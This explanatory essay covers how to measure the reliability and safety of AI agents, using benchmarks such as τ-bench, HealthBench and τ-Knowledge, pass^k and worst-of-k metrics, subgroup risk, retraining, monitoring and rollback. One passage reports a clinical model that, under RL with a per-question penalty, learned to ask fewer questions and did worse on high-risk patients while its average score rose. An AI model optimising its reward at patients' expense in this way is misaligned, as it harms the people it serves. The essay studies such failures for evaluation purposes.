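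*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a standard measure for customer service agents, tests them on invented retail and airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use its software, for example to change a booking. It succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and includes the required facts in its replies. This check can miss a broken rule, such as when the agent returns an order before the customer has confirmed.

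Their measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a single-attempt score of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on one attempt. It solved about 25% of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been 2% (0.61<sup>8</sup>), so it must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. Once a company has identified the tasks the model repeatedly fails, it can send them to its staff, so these failures are easier to plan for than random ones.

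Current models score much higher on single attempts. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on τ-bench and on a Japanese version of it. On the English tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% in the airline domain, 81% in retail and 85% in telecoms support. On the Japanese tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 91%, 85% and 99% in the same domains. Developers commonly use RL when training such models, but τ-bench tests the finished agent, however it was trained. The scores are averages of three attempts, and a model that averages 85% could solve anywhere from 27% to 85% of tasks on all of eight attempts.

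Errors in a benchmark can matter more than the differences between models. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid, for instance because the customer's instructions did not specify which payment card to use. They also found that the benchmark's software left out of its scores any attempts that repeatedly ended in empty or garbled replies. As a result, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but only 28.7% when the team counted those attempts as failures.

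Scores fall again on harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks in which the agent must find the rules, and some of its own tools, among about 700 documents. The best model solved 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and no model solved more than 13.4% in all four attempts. When the researchers supplied the right documents, the best score was still only 39.7%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists three models at just over 50%, but doesn't report how many tasks they solve on every one of several attempts. Even a perfect score on 97 tasks would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

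Ranking models by their average score can favour the less reliable one. On another agent benchmark, CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 for success on a single attempt (68% against 67%) but lower for success on all three attempts (53% against 58%).

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released over about two years, five times on each task. Accuracy rose considerably across these releases, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on a test of general assistance. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, as customers often do.

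Pass^k treats each attempt as a success or a failure, but health advice can also be partly right. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, with answers scored against rubrics written by physicians. Its worst-of-k measure takes the lowest score among k answers to the same conversation, then averages these lowest scores across conversations. Suppose a model's answer scores 0.8 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise. Its average score is 0.74, but the lowest of eight answers would score 0.46 on average. The worst-of-eight score is closer to what a health service needs to know, since a patient who gets a bad answer doesn't see the better ones.

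### One good run in twelve

Developers also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On Toloka's *TAU manufacturing*, a benchmark built on τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of tasks in at least one of five attempts and 6% in all five.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) used RL to train a small medical language model to question a simulated patient and then choose an action. The three tasks were prescription refills, emergency diagnosis and dosing. They counted a case as supported if at least one of twelve runs came close to the best possible score. A policy that comes that close in only one run in five would be expected to pass this test on 93% of cases (1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>).

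They warn that the measure does not show that a policy is safe to deploy, and one of their own results illustrates this. Before any RL, a model trained on examples that included few emergencies had at least one good run out of twelve on each of the 14 high-risk test cases, so it scored 100%. Its average result on those cases was −0.285, on a scale where a good decision earns close to 1. RL then raised the average to 0.092 but cut the share of cases with at least one good run to 14%, so a developer could report either an improvement or a sharp decline, depending on which number she chose.

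The any-of-k measure is useful before training, because RL cannot reinforce good behaviour that a model never produces. It also suits computer code, where a program can run the tests and keep the version that works. It suits patient care less well, because a patient gets one run and nobody picks the best of twelve for her.

### Perfect service, current staff or no service

The acceptable failure rate depends partly on the service people would otherwise get. Current staff are a fairer standard than perfection, which most human staff would also fail to meet, but the comparison has to use the same cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff make errors in 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. A new agent takes over the easy cases, makes errors in 2% of them, and passes all the hard ones to staff. In the company's records, the agent then has an error rate of 2% and staff have a rate of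 10%, although the agent is twice as likely as staff to get an easy case wrong.

For people who cannot reach staff, an agent should be compared with no service at all. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice about symptoms in 3% of cases, a nurse does so in 2%, and people left to themselves choose dangerously in 10%. If 80% of users could have reached a nurse, the average without the agent would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The agent improves on that average, but it is more dangerous than a nurse for the 80% who could have reached one. It would be sensible to offer the agent only to the other 20% and keep the nurse for everyone else.

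A developer who relies on this argument should measure the 10% instead of assuming it. In Bean and colleagues' randomised study of medical scenarios, members of the public did just as well without a language model as with one.

### Severity and frequency

A single failure rate treats a late refund and a fatal dose as equal. Rabanser and colleagues separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the consequences are, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Their safety score is

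1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%, though most people would prefer the first. The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes, but their safety formula has the same defect on a smaller scale. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity is better.

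The limit for serious harm should also depend on how many people will use the system. After 3,000 cases without serious harm, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If the system then makes one decision for each of a million people, it could seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on how independently the system acts. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

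For the worst harms, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight tests would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A developer who wants similar assurance about overdoses has to get it from the design, for example by setting a hard limit on the dose in ordinary software that engineers can check line by line.

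### A group that is 5% of users

Suppose a health app has a limit of 1% on harmful advice. It harms 0.2% of most users, but 15% of those with kidney disease, who make up 5% of the total. The average is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 15% = 0.94%,

so the app meets its limit. In general, if a group makes up a share s of users and the limit on the average is L, the group's own rate can be as high as L/s. Here that is 20%.

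A random sample of 300 cases would include only about 15 patients with kidney disease. Even if none of them came to harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the group's rate of harm would be 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 cases from the group, all without harm. Finding them would take either about 6,000 random cases or, with much less work, a deliberate search for such patients. Murphy and Saenz had only two high-risk patients among the 60 in their diagnosis test, and they accept that this is too few for firm conclusions.

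Checking many groups requires even more clean cases per group. With 20 groups and 95% confidence for each, one of the 20 limits could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them, the developer must set each limit at about 6/n instead of 3/n, which means about 600 clean cases per group for a limit of 1%. Few developers can collect that many for every group, so they have to limit the checks to groups that doctors or teachers have reason to worry about. Zhao adds that when the estimates are noisy, finding no difference between groups is not evidence that a policy affects them equally.

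### A retrained policy is a new policy

These counts apply only to the version that the developer tested. If version 1 has handled 30,000 cases without a failure and version 2 has handled 300, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most 1% for version 2, regardless of version 1's record.

For the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on examples of careful questioning, then updated it with RL. The reward was the value of the final decision minus 0.03 for each question asked.

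| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all cases | 0.318 | 0.431 |
| Average score, high-risk cases | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| Questions per case | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| High-risk cases with a good run among twelve | 100% | 100% |

The model had learned to ask fewer questions, and as a result it did worse with high-risk patients. Anyone who looked only at the overall average or the any-of-twelve score would have approved the update. The size of the decline is uncertain because the patients were simulated, only seven of the 60 were high-risk, and the table covers a single training run.

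Repeating the same training can also produce a different policy, as happened with the sepsis policies. Across three repeats of the same RL training on the diagnosis task, an average of 38% of moderate-risk cases had at least one good run out of twelve, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

Some of the old evidence can survive if an update is small. Suppose version 1's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the developer runs version 2 on a large set of stored cases and finds that it decides differently in 2% of them. Nobody has to judge any outcomes for this step, so it is cheap. She then tests 300 new cases of the kind where the two versions differ and finds no failures, which supports a limit of 1% for those cases. The overall rate for version 2 is then at most about

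0.01% + 2% × 1% = 0.03%,

or 3 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two limits could be wrong. Testing version 2 from scratch to the same limit would take about 10,000 clean cases.

This shortcut suits one-off decisions such as approving a refund. It is much less reliable for a course of treatment, where a different first dose puts the patient in a state that version 1 might never have produced. It is also of little use for a chat agent that words nearly every reply differently after an update.

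A policy that learns every day never keeps one version long enough to build up a record, but the developer can test whatever stays fixed, such as a maximum dose or the bounds on the probability of a message in the Oralytics toothbrushing trial. Evidence that the software enforces a bound remains valid for every policy the algorithm may learn within it, as long as the software doesn't change. The developer must separately determine whether the bound is tight enough to protect people under the worst policy it allows.

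### When the users change

A frozen policy can also become less safe if its mix of users changes. In the example, if the share of users with kidney disease rises from 5% to 20%, perhaps because a hospital starts to recommend the app, the average rate of harm rises from 0.94% to 3.16%, even though the app gives each patient the same advice as before.

If the mix of groups changes, a developer who recorded her test results by group can recalculate the average without a new test. This does not work if the same advice starts to have a different effect, because the old results measured the earlier effect. That can happen when a new drug interacts with the one the app recommends, or when a company changes its refund rules.

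The system itself may cause the change, since, as Zhao points out, users may learn to anticipate a policy once it is in use. For example, customers who discover that a second complaint always earns a refund may start complaining twice. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because companies move their databases and update the software that an agent depends on, and the agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

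### Monitoring, rollback and retesting

Monitoring can help the developer find such changes before they harm many people. Zhao's list of things to watch includes the policy's actions, how often staff override them, outcomes for each group, and the quality of incoming data. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the earlier version or a new trial.

The policy's actions are worth monitoring because they are visible immediately, while outcomes may take months. Suppose a refund agent handles 1,000 claims a day and normally refuses 20% of them. Random variation will usually move that rate by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, so a jump to 30% is a clear warning on the first day, before anyone has followed up with customers.

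A rollback trigger is a result that makes the company restore the previous version without further debate. Suppose a service with 1,000 conversations a day can tolerate an average of one serious error a day, and restores the old version after any day with five or more. At the tolerable rate, there will be a false alarm about once every nine months. If an update raises the average to five a day, there is a 56% chance each day of meeting the trigger, and about nine serious errors will occur on average by the end of the day it is met. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but interrupt the service more often.

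This method fails for rare harms in small services. If a clinic sees 20 patients a day and its system fails at the allowed limit of 1 in 10,000 patients, it should expect one failure every 500 days, so it cannot wait for a pattern. A single serious failure should be enough to stop the system until someone has found the cause.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes detailed logs and rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, among the basic safeguards for agents. To use them, the company must keep the old version in working order, together with the instructions and software it relied on, and must record which version served each user so that it can contact those affected. The old version's test results still apply only if the users and their circumstances have stayed much the same. Rollback also does not recover money paid to the wrong account or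 undo a missed diagnosis.

Only new test cases can supply the evidence that is missing after an update or a large change in users. Each version needs its own held-out cases, which limits how often the developer can responsibly update. A clinic that can check 100 cases a month needs three months to support a limit of 1%, and 25 years to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If it retrains its policy every month, it will never have enough evidence for either limit. A change control plan can specify the tests in advance, but the clinic still needs enough patients to carry them out.

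Clinics can shorten the wait by running the same frozen version and pooling their results. Fifty clinics of that size could check 30,000 cases in six months. The pooled limit would apply to the average across all fifty, so a clinic with unusual patients would still need to check some of its own cases.
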